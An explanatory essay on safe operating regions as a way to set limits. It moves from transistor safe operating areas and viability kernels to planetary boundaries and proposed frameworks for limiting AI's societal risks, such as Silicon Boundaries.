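# Safe operating regions as a way to set acceptable limits on AI risk

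## What a safe operating region is

A safe operating region is the set of combined conditions under which people judge an activity acceptably safe. Unlike an ordinary limit, it covers several quantities at once. A speed limit of 80 km/h applies in both sun and snow. A safe operating region for the same road would cover speed, visibility and surface grip together, so it would allow 80 km/h on a dry afternoon but not on ice. Electronics engineers define such regions for transistors, and drug manufacturers define them for production processes. Environmental scientists use the term "safe operating space" when they set planetary boundaries, which are limits on how far human activity may alter the Earth's natural systems. More recently, AI companies, regulators and researchers have begun to set or propose limits on AI, some on one quantity and some on several.

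A region's dimensions are the quantities or graded properties it covers. For an AI system, these might include what the system can do, how long it acts without a human check, and how many people can use it. The region's boundary is its edge. Somebody has to choose the boundary, and may well place it short of the point where harm begins. A single-metric limit is a rule that limits one measured quantity regardless of the others, as the road sign does.

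### Boxes and coupled regions

The simplest kind of region gives each dimension its own fixed limit. This makes a rectangle in two dimensions and a box in three, and we use "box" for any number of dimensions. An operator can check whether a setting is permitted by comparing each value with its own limit. In a coupled region, the limit on at least one dimension depends on the value of another, so an operator can't tell whether a given value is safe without knowing the others.

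A transistor, the component that controls current in an electronic circuit, illustrates the difference. Suppose one can take at most 10 amperes of current, 100 volts across its terminals, and 150 watts of heat. At 8 A and 80 V, each value is within its own limit. But the heat is the product of the two, 640 W, which is more than four times the limit, so the transistor will burn out. The permitted current at any voltage V up to 100 V is the smaller of 10 A and 150/V. That gives 10 A up to 15 V, 3 A at 50 V, and a little under 1.9 A at 80 V. On a plot of current against voltage, the current and voltage limits enclose a rectangle, and more than half of its area is above the power limit.

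One could shrink the box until every corner is safe. Limits of 15 V and 10 A would work, as would 30 V and 5 A, or 100 V and 1.5 A. But each of these boxes covers only about a third of the settings that the transistor can handle. A box drawn around a coupled region therefore includes dangerous combinations, excludes safe ones, or does both.

Drug manufacturers have faced the same problem. Their regulators use the term "design space" for the combinations of process settings and material properties, such as temperature and mixing speed, that yield an acceptable product. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)* notes that setting a separate range for each factor will usually exclude some workable combinations. Under the international guideline ICH Q8(R2), quoted in QbDWorks' *Design Space in QbD*, a combination of proven acceptable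 ranges is not a design space. A manufacturer establishes each of these ranges by varying one factor while holding the others constant, which doesn't show what happens when two change together. Mapping the interactions takes more work, but once the regulator has assessed and approved the design space, according to BioPharm International, the manufacturer can move within it without this counting as a change to the process.

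Boxes are still useful because they are easy to write down and check, and different people can watch different dimensions without talking to each other. A box also requires less knowledge. If raising any value only makes conditions worse, testing the corner where every value is at its limit is enough to show that the whole box is safe. The drawback is that a box excludes some safe conditions, and how much that matters depends on how much anyone wants to operate in them.

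### Why manufacturers publish a safe operating area

For power transistors, the region is called the safe operating area, and manufacturers print it as a chart of current against voltage. STMicroelectronics' *Correlation between rectangular and triangular power pulses* (2025) gives three reasons for having one. It lets the device run without damage, it helps engineers choose the right part and design the circuits that protect it, and it prevents failures such as thermal runaway, in which heating causes more heating.

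In real charts, the limits depend on each other more than in the example above. A transistor fails when its interior gets too hot, so the power it can withstand depends on how warm its case already is and how long the pulse lasts. *Using MOSFET Safe Operating Area Curves in Your Design* (Wallace, 2023) works through the limits for a Texas Instruments MOSFET, a common type of power transistor. At 12 V, for a 10-millisecond pulse, the device can safely carry 7.3 A if its case is at 25 °C, but only 2.9 A at 100 °C. Doubling the pulse length to 20 milliseconds lowers these limits to 6.1 A and 2.4 A. An engineer who remembered only the 7.3 A limit could therefore run a hot device at more than double its safe current.

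Barr, a product marketing engineer at Texas Instruments, describes five limits that together set the line on the chart. Engineers can calculate four of them from known properties of the part, but they have to measure the fifth, the onset of thermal runaway. Under some conditions, a slightly hotter patch of the chip conducts more current, which heats it further, until most of the current concentrates in one spot and destroys it. This onset is a tipping point, beyond which a system changes abruptly or in a way that is hard to reverse. To find it, the company applies electrical pulses of various voltages and durations to one device after another until each fails, and fits lines through the failures. It then lowers those lines by 30 to 40 percent, depending on how much the parts vary.

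The industry has no common rule for that last step, so each manufacturer decides for itself. Barr reports that some competitors are equally conservative, while others publish the actual failure points as their guaranteed area. Two data sheets can therefore show the same curve even if one includes a wide margin and the other includes none, and a buyer can't tell which is which without the failure data. Barr has a product to sell, but the claim that there is no standard doesn't depend on that.

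### An invented example: misuse of an AI model

The same reasoning carries over to AI with a toy model. The numbers here are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that

expected successful misuses per year = users × misuse rate × chance of success

where the misuse rate is the number of serious attempts per user per year, and the chance of success is how often the model's help turns an attempt into actual harm. Let the misuse rate be one in a million, and suppose society will tolerate at most 0.05 successful misuses a year, or one every twenty years on average.

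With 1 million users there is one misuse attempt a year, so its chance of success must be no higher than 5%. If a regulator applied that 5% limit to every model, it would be the wrong limit for models with more or fewer users.

| Users | Chance of success | Expected successful misuses per year | 5% cap | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 0.05 | permits | permits |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.005 | forbids | permits |
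| 10 million | 5% | 0.5 | permits | forbids |

The cap needlessly forbids a far more dangerous model that only 10,000 people can use, even though that model stays at a tenth of the tolerated level. It also allows a model at exactly 5% with 10 million users, which produces ten times the tolerated level. The coupled boundary limits the chance of success to 50,000 divided by the number of users, or 0.5% at 10 million users. Below 50,000 users the formula permits any chance, even certain success, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

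The suspicion is fair, because the model treats a year with one small fraud and a year with one epidemic as equal, and it holds the misuse rate fixed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that risk depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and on how well society has prepared, as well as on what a model can do. Willingness probably depends on capability. Suppose misusers seek out whatever works, so that the misuse rate rises in proportion to the chance of success and equals one in a million when that chance is 5%. The 50% model then attracts ten times as many attempts per user, and with 10,000 users it produces 0.05 successful misuses a year. That is exactly the limit, so its tenfold margin is gone. Vetting the 10,000 users would lower the misuse rate. Where the boundary falls therefore depends on how the two dimensions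 interact, which for AI is mostly a matter of judgement. Some proposals accept that they interact but don't give a formula. Toh and Jain (2026), for example, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would narrow access as capability rises.

### Safe now, but already doomed

So far we have called a setting safe or unsafe based on the system's state when someone checks it. This can mislead when the system has momentum, as many do.

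A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/10, or 40 metres. At 30 metres from the wall, the car is undamaged and has not broken a rule against touching the wall. But if the driver can only brake, the car is certain to hit the wall, at about 10 m/s. To be safe at 30 metres, it could be travelling at no more than about 17 m/s.

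Roboticists call such a position an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* extends the definition to moving obstacles and to obstacles that a robot's sensors have not yet picked up. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows how the doomed region spreads with speed. At a standstill it coincides with the obstacle itself, and it then grows with the square of the speed although the obstacle never changes. A test of AI driving systems, *ReactBench-AD* (2026), had to allow for this when it placed sudden hazards in a car's path. At the shortest look-ahead time, half a second, no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could have prevented the collision in 22% of the samples in one data set and 28% in another. (The calculation kept the car on its original path, so a swerve might have saved some of them.)

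In viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems can stay within constraints, the viability kernel is the set of states from which safety can still be maintained. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines the kernel in terms of failure states, which the system must never enter. A state belongs to the kernel if at least one way of controlling the system from there avoids failure for all future time. The kernel is the largest safe set, and a system that leaves it will fail within a finite time no matter how it is controlled. For the car, with braking as its only control, the kernel contains every pair of speed and distance for which the distance exceeds the stopping distance. The safe limit on speed therefore depends on the distance, entirely because of the car's dynamics.

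"At least one way" means that the kernel marks where safety is possible but not guaranteed. A driver at 50 metres who never brakes will still crash. The kernel also depends on the controls available. If the car at 30 metres has better brakes, which slow it at 8 m/s² instead of 5, it stops in 25 metres, so the same speed and distance now lie inside the kernel. If the driver is then inattentive for one second, the car covers 20 metres before braking begins, which puts it outside again. Stronger safeguards and faster detection enlarge the safe operating region, and losing them shrinks it even if nothing else changes.

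Environmental researchers use the idea for slower systems. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake that has to stay free of algal overgrowth while the farms around it remain in business. From outside the kernel, even the most severe controls cannot keep both within their limits. *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries* (Mathias et al., 2017) studies which states of the climate and economy can still keep carbon dioxide at or below 550 parts per million until 2100. The later the starting date, the more the outcome depends on the carbon already in the air, because that stock is easier to control early. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (Gazeau, 2026) defines a useful measure for such cases called the reserve time, which is roughly the distance left to a critical level divided by the speed of approach.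 If a response takes longer than the reserve time, the system crosses the critical level however good the response is.

AI policy has a fairly direct parallel. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development should they later want to. Barnett lists fifteen pathways and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes continued progress in training methods. It also includes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, since nobody could confirm that every copy was gone. Such a release might do no immediate harm, but it would leave governments less able to restrain AI later. Barnett also warns that governments may be unable to tell when they reach the point of no return, and so recommends acting conservatively. The ratings are one researcher's judgement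 and are not derived from equations of motion, and a reader could reasonably move several pathways to another group.

The kernel is hard to find even with equations. LaValle notes that, if the system is at all complicated, there is no practical way to determine accurately whether failure is already unavoidable from a given state. Computer methods usually divide the possible states into a grid, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) cautions that a kernel computed this way can classify unsafe states as safe. The usual remedy is a wider margin, but it is hard to say how wide it should be when nobody knows how fast the system is moving.

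### Thresholds, and four questions to ask of any limit

Most existing limits on AI are thresholds of one of three kinds. A compute threshold is a limit or legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model is judged to need stronger safeguards or a halt. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites an example from Anthropic, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite an example from US aviation, a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

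In the toy model, the 5% cap is a capability threshold and the limit of 0.05 misuses a year is a risk threshold. A compute threshold would be based on the size of the training run, as a rough guide to the chance of success. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly related to the harm. All three thresholds can also be part of a larger region, for instance when a company permits a given capability only with a given safeguard in place.

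Several questions help in comparing limits as different as these. The first is which dimensions the limit covers. A cap on capability alone, for example, does not restrict the number of users. The second is what the boundary is based on, which may be a measured failure point, a level of harm that someone has decided to tolerate, a round number, or what the best current systems do. The third is whether the limit on one dimension changes with the others and, if so, whether anyone has written down how.

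AI differs most from the transistor on the last question, what evidence supports the boundary. Texas Instruments can destroy as many devices as it needs to find out where they fail, but nobody can do that with a society. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls the safe operating envelope of a general-purpose AI system "far from intuitive" because, unlike a transistor, such a system can discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. Developers also keep retraining it, so a boundary that testers located correctly last year may since have moved.

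## Planetary boundaries: the environmental model

Although environmental scientists can't test the Earth to destruction, 28 of them, led by Johan Rockström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, proposed limits for it. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) identified nine processes that keep the Earth's environment stable, including the climate, the ozone layer and the nitrogen cycle. The group suggested numerical limits for seven of these, and called the conditions inside all the limits the safe operating space for humanity. They described the numbers as rough first estimates and had some confidence in only three.

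### How to set a boundary

The method has four steps. The first is to choose a process whose disruption could cause unacceptable global change, soon enough that today's decisions still affect the outcome.

The second is to choose a control variable, a measurable quantity that represents the process. Rockström and colleagues wanted variables that apply across the whole process, track it robustly and have reliable data. Beyond that they chose pragmatically, using a measure of damage for biodiversity (the extinction rate) and a measure of human pressure for phosphorus (the amount that flows into the sea).

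The third step is to estimate where danger begins. The estimate is normally a range, called the zone of uncertainty. The fourth step is to set the boundary at the cautious end of that range.

One of the main climate dangers is the loss of the polar ice sheets. Evidence from the past 65 million years suggests that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm), give or take 100. The authors therefore set the zone of uncertainty at 350 to 550 ppm and the boundary at 350. The air already held about 387 ppm in 2009. One weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that ice sheets may not melt at the concentration at which they formed.

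A rough calculation gives the eventual warming at these concentrations. Climate models at the time gave about 3 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Including slow effects, such as shrinking ice sheets, raised the estimate to about 6 °C. The concentration before industrialisation was 280 ppm, so if every doubling adds the same amount of warming, the eventual warming is the warming per doubling times log₂(concentration/280).

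| Carbon dioxide | Warming at 3 °C per doubling | Warming at 6 °C per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 350 ppm | 1.0 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 450 ppm | 2.1 °C | 4.1 °C |
| 550 ppm | 2.9 °C | 5.8 °C |

At 350 ppm, warming stays just under 2 °C even with the slow effects. This fits the paper's remark that its boundary would probably also keep warming within the 2 °C limit governments were then discussing.

Carbon dioxide isn't the only influence on the climate, so the framework has a second control variable, radiative forcing. This is the change in the Earth's energy balance since pre-industrial times, and its boundary is 1 watt per square metre. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) puts carbon dioxide at 423 ppm, between the boundary and a "high-risk line" of 450 ppm. It puts forcing at 2.97, almost twice its high-risk line of 1.5. The 2026 readings from Globaïa (2026),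 the studio that draws the report's figures, are 426 ppm and 3.1. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the 2026 assessment places climate change in the high-risk zone, so the worse of the two readings seems to determine the zone.

### Evidence and value judgments

Rockström and colleagues distinguish thresholds from boundaries. A threshold is a fact about how the Earth responds, regardless of what people prefer, while a boundary is a number people choose at what they consider a safe distance from the threshold.

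The carbon dioxide figure shows how much the choice of boundary matters. The ice record supports a range of 350 to 550 ppm and does not require setting the boundary at the bottom. A government willing to accept more risk could choose 450 ppm from the same evidence. The world was below that level in 2009 and would still be below it at 426 ppm. There is less room for such a choice with forcing, because the 2009 estimate of 1.6 was already above the top of its zone of uncertainty, 1.5, although the error range on the measurement ran from 0.6 to 2.4.

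The choice of reference state is a value judgment too. The planetary boundaries framework measures acceptable change against the Holocene, the relatively stable period of about 10,000 years in which people developed agriculture and built cities. Its authors argue that societies have invested so much in those conditions that we must treat them as the desirable state. That is a good reason, but we can't derive it from a climate record. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (Bertolami and Nyström, 2026) makes the related point that resilience, a system's capacity to absorb shocks and keep its main properties, is neither good nor bad in itself, because it can also hold a system in a state that nobody wants.

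According to the paper, the right position for a boundary also depends on how well societies cope. A coast with good sea defences can tolerate a longer overshoot of the climate boundary than one without. The boundary can therefore move even if the physics stays the same, much as better brakes enlarged the safe region for the car in the previous section.

### From three crossed boundaries to seven

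In 2009 the authors judged that humanity had crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The timeline in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* gives the later counts. A 2015 revision in the journal *Science* added land use, bringing the total to four. The total had reached six by 2023, when a third version put numbers on all nine boundaries for the first time. Sakschewski and colleagues added ocean acidification in 2025, and the total is still seven in the 2026 edition of the Planetary Health Check, the annual assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK).

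It is tempting to read these counts as a record of steady decline. But the scientists also changed what they measured.

| Process | Limit in 2009 | Limit in 2025 | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 350 ppm carbon dioxide | 350 ppm carbon dioxide | 423 ppm |
| Nitrogen | 35 million tonnes a year taken from the air for human use | 62 million tonnes a year fixed for agriculture | 165 million tonnes |
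| Land use | At most 15% of ice-free land as cropland | At least 75% of original forest remaining | 59% |
| Fresh water | 4,000 km³ consumed a year | At most 12.9% of land with disturbed streamflow | 22.6% |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of at least 2.75 | Aragonite saturation of at least 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Synthetic substances | None | 0% released without adequate safety testing | Crossed, no figure given |

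The four boundaries that joined the list after 2009 are the last four in the table, and every one of them has a new variable, a new limit or both. In 2009 crops covered about 12% of the land and people consumed about 2,600 km³ of water a year, so both were inside their limits. Nobody can say from the table whether they would be outside those limits today. (The revisions don't all make the limits stricter. The nitrogen figure went up, though it now covers a narrower set of activities.)

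Ocean acidification is the process closest to its boundary. Corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells from the mineral aragonite, and dissolved carbon dioxide reduces the material available for it in seawater. Below an aragonite saturation of 1, unprotected shells begin to dissolve. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 80% of the pre-industrial average saturation, a figure they call subjective. They chose it to keep polar surface water from becoming corrosive and to keep most corals in adequate conditions. With a pre-industrial average of 3.44, the boundary was 2.75. Sakschewski and colleagues use a new estimate of 3.57, which raises the boundary to 2.86. The 2025 value of 2.84 is therefore unsafe, though it would have been safe under the old boundary, which is now the high-risk line.

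The deterioration is still real. Carbon dioxide rose by 36 ppm between the 2009 and 2025 assessments while its limit stayed the same, and aragonite saturation fell from about 2.9. But the number of boundaries crossed, seven of nine, is a poor measure of how fast conditions are worsening, and the control variables are a better one.

### Why interactions shrink the safe space

Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption, which they called strong, that humanity had not crossed any of the others. In the same paper they estimated that humanity had already crossed three, which would make the assumption false from the start. In the terms of the previous section, they drew a box around a region they knew was coupled.

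They gave examples of the coupling without calculating its size. If a warmer climate dries out farmland, less land can safely go to crops, so the land boundary tightens. Effects can also reach distant regions. In one simulation, replacing the rainforests of the Amazon, Africa and the Indian archipelago with bare ground changed temperatures as far away as Tibet, where glaciers are a main source of water for roughly 500 million people. The authors concede that clearing every tropical forest is an extreme case. PIK's *Planetary Boundary Initiative Newsletter* lists a 2026 *Nature* paper on the Amazon's own threshold, *Deforestation-induced drying lowers Amazon climate threshold*, and links to a summary that puts the lowered threshold for the forest's degradation below 2 °C of warming.

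Lade and colleagues (2020), in *Human impacts on planetary boundaries amplified by Earth system interactions*, tried to cover the whole network of interactions between the planetary boundary processes. They surveyed what scientists knew about how each process affects the others, assigned provisional strengths to the links, and worked out how an impact on one process spreads. They found a dense network in which most of the knock-on effects add to the original damage. Because the strengths are provisional, the finding that interactions mostly amplify damage is more reliable than any particular figure.

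A toy calculation shows why amplification shrinks the space. Scale two pressures, x and y, so that each has a limit of 1 when the other is absent. Then let each add a tenth of its own size to the other. The conditions for safety become

x + 0.1y ≤ 1 and y + 0.1x ≤ 1.

If the two pressures are equal, neither can now exceed 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which is a small reduction. But with nine pressures, each adding a tenth of itself to each of the other eight, the highest common level is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Links that have little effect individually can together reduce the permitted pressure by almost half. Crossing one boundary also lowers the limits on the others. In the two-pressure case, if y is at twice its limit, the limit on x falls to 0.8.

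Real interaction strengths are scarce. Bertolami and Nyström write the total human pressure H on the Earth as

H = Σ hᵢ + Σ gᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ + further terms,

where each h is the human impact on one of the nine processes, relative to its Holocene value, and each g is the strength of an interaction. A positive g makes two pressures together worse than their sum, and a negative g makes them partly cancel. They report an earlier estimate for one pair, carbon dioxide and ocean acidity, whose interaction came to about 10% of the individual contributions. Nine processes form 36 pairs. The Earth Commission, an international group of scientists founded in 2019, still lists the modelling of interactions as work for 2024 to 2027, according to Rockström, Denton and colleagues, in *Charting a Transformational Course Toward a Safe and Just Future*.

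Some pressures offset each other. In 2009, the cooling effect of aerosols, tiny particles that come partly from pollution, roughly cancelled the warming from greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, so a carbon dioxide limit of 350 ppm matched a forcing limit of 1 watt per square metre. If people clean up the air and change nothing else, some of that cooling disappears and the safe level of carbon dioxide falls. An improvement on one dimension can therefore tighten the limit on another, which a list of separate limits would not show.

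### Reaching safety and keeping it

Even a perfect set of coupled boundaries would describe only the present state. It wouldn't tell a government that is outside them whether it can get back, or one inside them whether it can ever relax. Heitzig and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify states by exactly these prospects. They start with a set of desirable states. They then compare where the system goes if left alone with where management could take it. The main regions are these:

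| Region | Condition now | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Desirable | Stays desirable without any management |
| Glade | Desirable | Management can reach a shelter without leaving desirable conditions |
| Lake | Desirable | Management can keep conditions desirable forever, or reach a shelter by passing through undesirable ones |
| Backwater | Desirable | No shelter is in reach, but permanent management can keep conditions desirable |
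| Dark upstream | Undesirable | Management can still reach a shelter |
| Trench | Undesirable | No management can restore desirable conditions |

The first four all belong to the viability kernel, because a system that starts in any of them can stay safe indefinitely. But they call for different decisions. For example, a patient in the region called a lake has an illness that a daily drug keeps painless, but that only an operation with a painful recovery can cure. Staying on the drug avoids pain only as long as deliveries continue, while the operation ends the dependence on the drug but causes weeks of pain. Mathematics can show that the patient faces this choice, but it doesn't determine which option the patient should take.

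The count of crossed planetary boundaries doesn't show whether the Earth can still return to the safe space (a "dark upstream" in the classification of Heitzig and colleagues) or no longer can (a "trench"). The ozone layer shows that return is sometimes possible. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone, and ozone levels outside the polar regions stopped declining. Sakschewski and colleagues believe that the way back to the safe space as a whole is still open, though closing fast. Testing that with the classification would require a model of the Earth, a list of the controls that governments could really use, and knowledge of how long each overshoot can last before it pushes the Earth past a threshold. Rockström and colleagues list this last point among the main uncertainties.

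### The dispute over thresholds

The original case for planetary boundaries relied heavily on tipping points, but several of the nine processes have no known global tipping point. Rockström and colleagues considered a global threshold unlikely for land use and did not know whether one existed for nitrogen. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) argued in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* that the science for a global tipping point in species loss was implausible and that policies based on one would do harm.

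The 2009 paper already contains a reply. It does not claim that every process has a global threshold, and it includes those without one for two reasons. Many local collapses, such as lakes choked by algae, can add up to a global problem. A slow loss, such as the loss of forests that store carbon, can also push another process, such as the climate, towards its own threshold. For ozone, the paper sets the boundary outside the polar regions, where there is no clear threshold, even though the Antarctic ozone hole was a textbook example of one. It does so because ozone thinning outside the polar regions would harm far more people and ecosystems.

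This reply justifies having a limit, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to set it. For the ice sheets, the range is tied to a physical change. But the boundary for extinctions is 10 species per million a year, ten times a proposed natural background rate of 1, and the boundary for nitrogen was about a quarter of what land ecosystems fix naturally. Someone who proposed five times the background rate, or a third of natural fixation, would be hard to refute. The paper describes these positions as highly uncertain. It calls the extinction rate an interim indicator, because science can't yet offer a measure that captures biodiversity's overall role in regulating the Earth. It also notes that species don't all matter equally, since losing a top predator or a reef-building coral damages an ecosystem more than losing most other species.

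Another objection is that a limit invites people to use up everything below it. Schlesinger (2009), in the commentary *Thresholds risk prolonged degradation*, warned that waiting for a threshold allows much avoidable damage in the meantime. The wording of the original paper gives this some support. It refers to an "allowed" expansion of cropland from 12% to 15% of the land, about 400 million hectares. It also describes "some room for maneuvering" between fresh water consumption of 2,600 km³ and the limit of 4,000, although an estimated quarter of the world's river basins already ran dry before reaching the sea.

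Rockström and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. They put each boundary at the cautious end of its range and urged extreme caution in approaching any of them. They also wanted regional limits alongside the global ones, since where people take water matters as much as how much they take. Rockström, Denton and colleagues have since accepted that staying within safe limits may not prevent harm to people, so the Earth Commission sets separate "just" boundaries to reduce such harm. This concedes the critics' main point, that a limit chosen to keep the Earth stable does not measure how much damage is acceptable.

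### What another field would need

To apply the method to another field, people would first have to agree on a reference state. For planetary boundaries, that state is the Holocene, about 10,000 years of relatively stable conditions that most people want to keep. A young technology such as AI has no comparable period, so people applying the method to it would have to state explicitly which conditions they want to preserve.

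Another field adopting this model would need evidence about dangers it hasn't yet experienced. The range for carbon dioxide came from evidence of a time long before humans, when the planet was free of ice. Without such a natural record, the field would have to rely on accidents, experiments or models. Its zones of uncertainty might then be too wide to be useful, since a boundary set at the cautious end of a very wide zone could forbid nearly everything.

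The control variables must be measurable regularly, by a method that stays the same long enough to show a trend. When scientists improve the method, they should report the new reading against both the old limit and the new one, so that readers can tell whether conditions have worsened or the limit has become stricter. The number of possible interactions between dimensions grows quickly as dimensions are added. Five dimensions form 10 pairs and nine form 36, before counting interactions among three or more. Researchers who can't estimate these interactions should at least state which other limits they assume people are keeping.

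The boundary for synthetic substances shows that a limit can be set even when the danger level cannot be determined. The 2009 framework set no number for chemical pollution because 80,000 to 100,000 chemicals were on the market, with toxicity data for only a few thousand and almost no knowledge of their combined effects. The present boundary instead limits the share of synthetic chemicals that companies release without adequate safety testing, and sets that share at zero. People can apply it without knowing how much pollution the Earth can take, but they have to agree on what counts as adequate testing.

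## Silicon Boundaries and the Doughnut: limits based on what society can absorb

At least two groups of researchers have tried to apply the planetary model to AI. Both start from what a society needs to function, then ask how much AI, and what kind, it can absorb. In March 2026, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs launched a framework called Silicon Boundaries. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply the Doughnut, an older framework that adds a minimum standard of living to the planetary limits.

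In the Oxford programme's first report, published in March 2026, its directors Thomä and Caldecott start from the premise that societies, like ecosystems, depend on certain conditions, which AI can wear down. People must trust each other to some degree, institutions must work, and most people must have a place in the economy and be healthy enough to take it up. The current version of the framework, on the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* page, places a boundary where AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. Together the boundaries enclose a safe operating space, and the group warns that crossing one may set off changes that society cannot reverse.

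A limit of this kind can account for combined harms that tests of individual models miss. Ten companies might each release an office assistant that is harmless on its own, and between them remove most of the entry-level jobs in a city. But the limit doesn't determine which of the ten should stop. Environmental researchers have the same problem when they divide a planetary boundary among countries. Fanning and Raworth (2025) point out in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* that this first requires a sharing principle, such as equality or sovereignty. The Oxford group proposes to ask whether a given company enlarges or shrinks the safe operating space, but this doesn't set a quota for each company.

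### Nine categories, 45 boundaries and no numbers

The framework sorts its boundaries into nine categories. The counts below come from the March report.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity and shared reality | 6 | AI agents that pass as people on a large scale |
| Social cohesion and connectedness | 5 | Loneliness and social fragmentation |
| Political stability | 4 | Micro-targeted manipulation |
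| Economic participation and distribution | 5 | Displaced workers with stranded skills |
| Physical and mental health | 5 | Addictive design |
| Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence | 6 | AI-enabled cyber-attacks |
| Financial stability and capital misallocation | 3 | Overinvestment in computing infrastructure |
| Rights, consent and human dignity | 6 | AI systems that nobody can recall or switch off |
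| Environmental sustainability | 5 | Energy and water use of data centres |

In March, Thomä and Caldecott spoke of "over thirty" boundaries, and the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group now gives the number as 45. The group probably counted more exactly rather than adding boundaries, because the entries in the March report already add up to 45 and both versions are numbered 0.1.

The total means little in any case, because the entries are of different kinds. Loneliness is a harm, addictive design is a cause of harm, and collecting biometric data without consent is a practice for which the limit could be zero, as it is for untested chemicals in the planetary framework. Some entries also overlap, such as youth mental health, listed under social cohesion, and developmental harm to young people, listed under health. The authors say that the boundaries often reinforce each other, but they have not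 published how strong these links are, and there are 990 possible pairs among the 45 boundaries.

The authors developed the concept in September 2025, then spent about six months on workshops, interviews and a literature review. These methods are a sensible way to collect concerns, but they can't show how much of anything a society can bear. The March report left the definitions and thresholds of individual boundaries to a later version. One of its diagrams compares carbon with silicon. The carbon side shows a limit of 1.5 °C, while the silicon side has question marks next to screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power.

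No numbers have appeared since. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group (2026) held a session on the framework at its annual summit in June 2026, and one of the questions for discussion was still how to measure the boundaries. As of December 2026, the group says it is "now defining workable thresholds". It plans to use expert scoring in the three-year programme, so the first numbers may well be a panel's judgements.

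The group has made more progress on scenarios, which it writes mainly for investors. If governments or consumers hold AI back to protect society, data centres and technology shares could lose much of their value. The group calls this possibility the Silicon Bubble, after earlier arguments that climate policy would leave fossil fuel companies with reserves they couldn't burn. Its four scenarios therefore combine two risks, one to AI investments and one to the stability of society. Both risks are low in "Goldilocks". In "Luddite", society is safe but the industry does badly because new rules, a public backlash and poor returns hold AI back. In "Gilded Cage", AI spreads and does serious harm, but the industry thrives in a two-tier economy. In "Icarus", both society and the industry suffer. Gilded Cage is the most instructive of the four because it means healthy share prices would not be evidence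 that society is inside the boundaries.

### Costs and benefits inside the line

The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group has given more than one answer to the question of when rising AI use takes society to a boundary. In the group's launch statement, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Caldecott put the boundary where AI "begins to erode" one of the conditions society needs. In the next sentence, Caldecott put it where the costs start to outweigh the benefits. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart these two points can be.

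Let u be the amount of AI use and 4u its benefit. Suppose AI does no harm to stability up to u = 3, and beyond that the harm is (u − 3)², in the same units as the benefit.

| AI use | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 | Erosion begins |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 16 | A little more AI does as much harm as good |
| 9 | 36 | 36 | 0 | Total harm equals total benefit |

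Taken literally, the current definition puts the boundary at 9, where society is no better off than it would be without AI. Most economists would stop at 5, where the net benefit is largest. If there is also a tipping point at 7, a boundary at 9 gives no protection against it.

Suppose AI becomes twice as useful, so its benefit is 8u, while the harm stays the same. Erosion still begins at 3, but the break-even point moves from 9 to about 13.3, where the harm is nearly three times as great as it was at the old boundary. The "safe" space has grown even though society is no more resilient. By contrast, the planetary boundary for carbon dioxide stays at 350 ppm regardless of how much oil is worth.

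Thomä and Caldecott count AI's benefits because they regard its potential for good as a real difference from carbon. A limit that ignored this potential could give up large medical gains to avoid a slight loss of trust. Somebody has to weigh the benefits against the harms. In the planetary method, people do this openly, after scientists have estimated where the danger begins. If the definition of the boundary already includes that judgment, two people can agree on every fact about AI and still put the boundary in different places, and no measurement will settle their disagreement. Thomä and Caldecott admit that they don't know where the total harm overtakes the benefits. They mention welfare, GDP and ecosystem health as possible measures, which could easily give three different answers. "Begins to erode" is the better definition for measurement, although it would need a margin for erosion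 too slight to matter.

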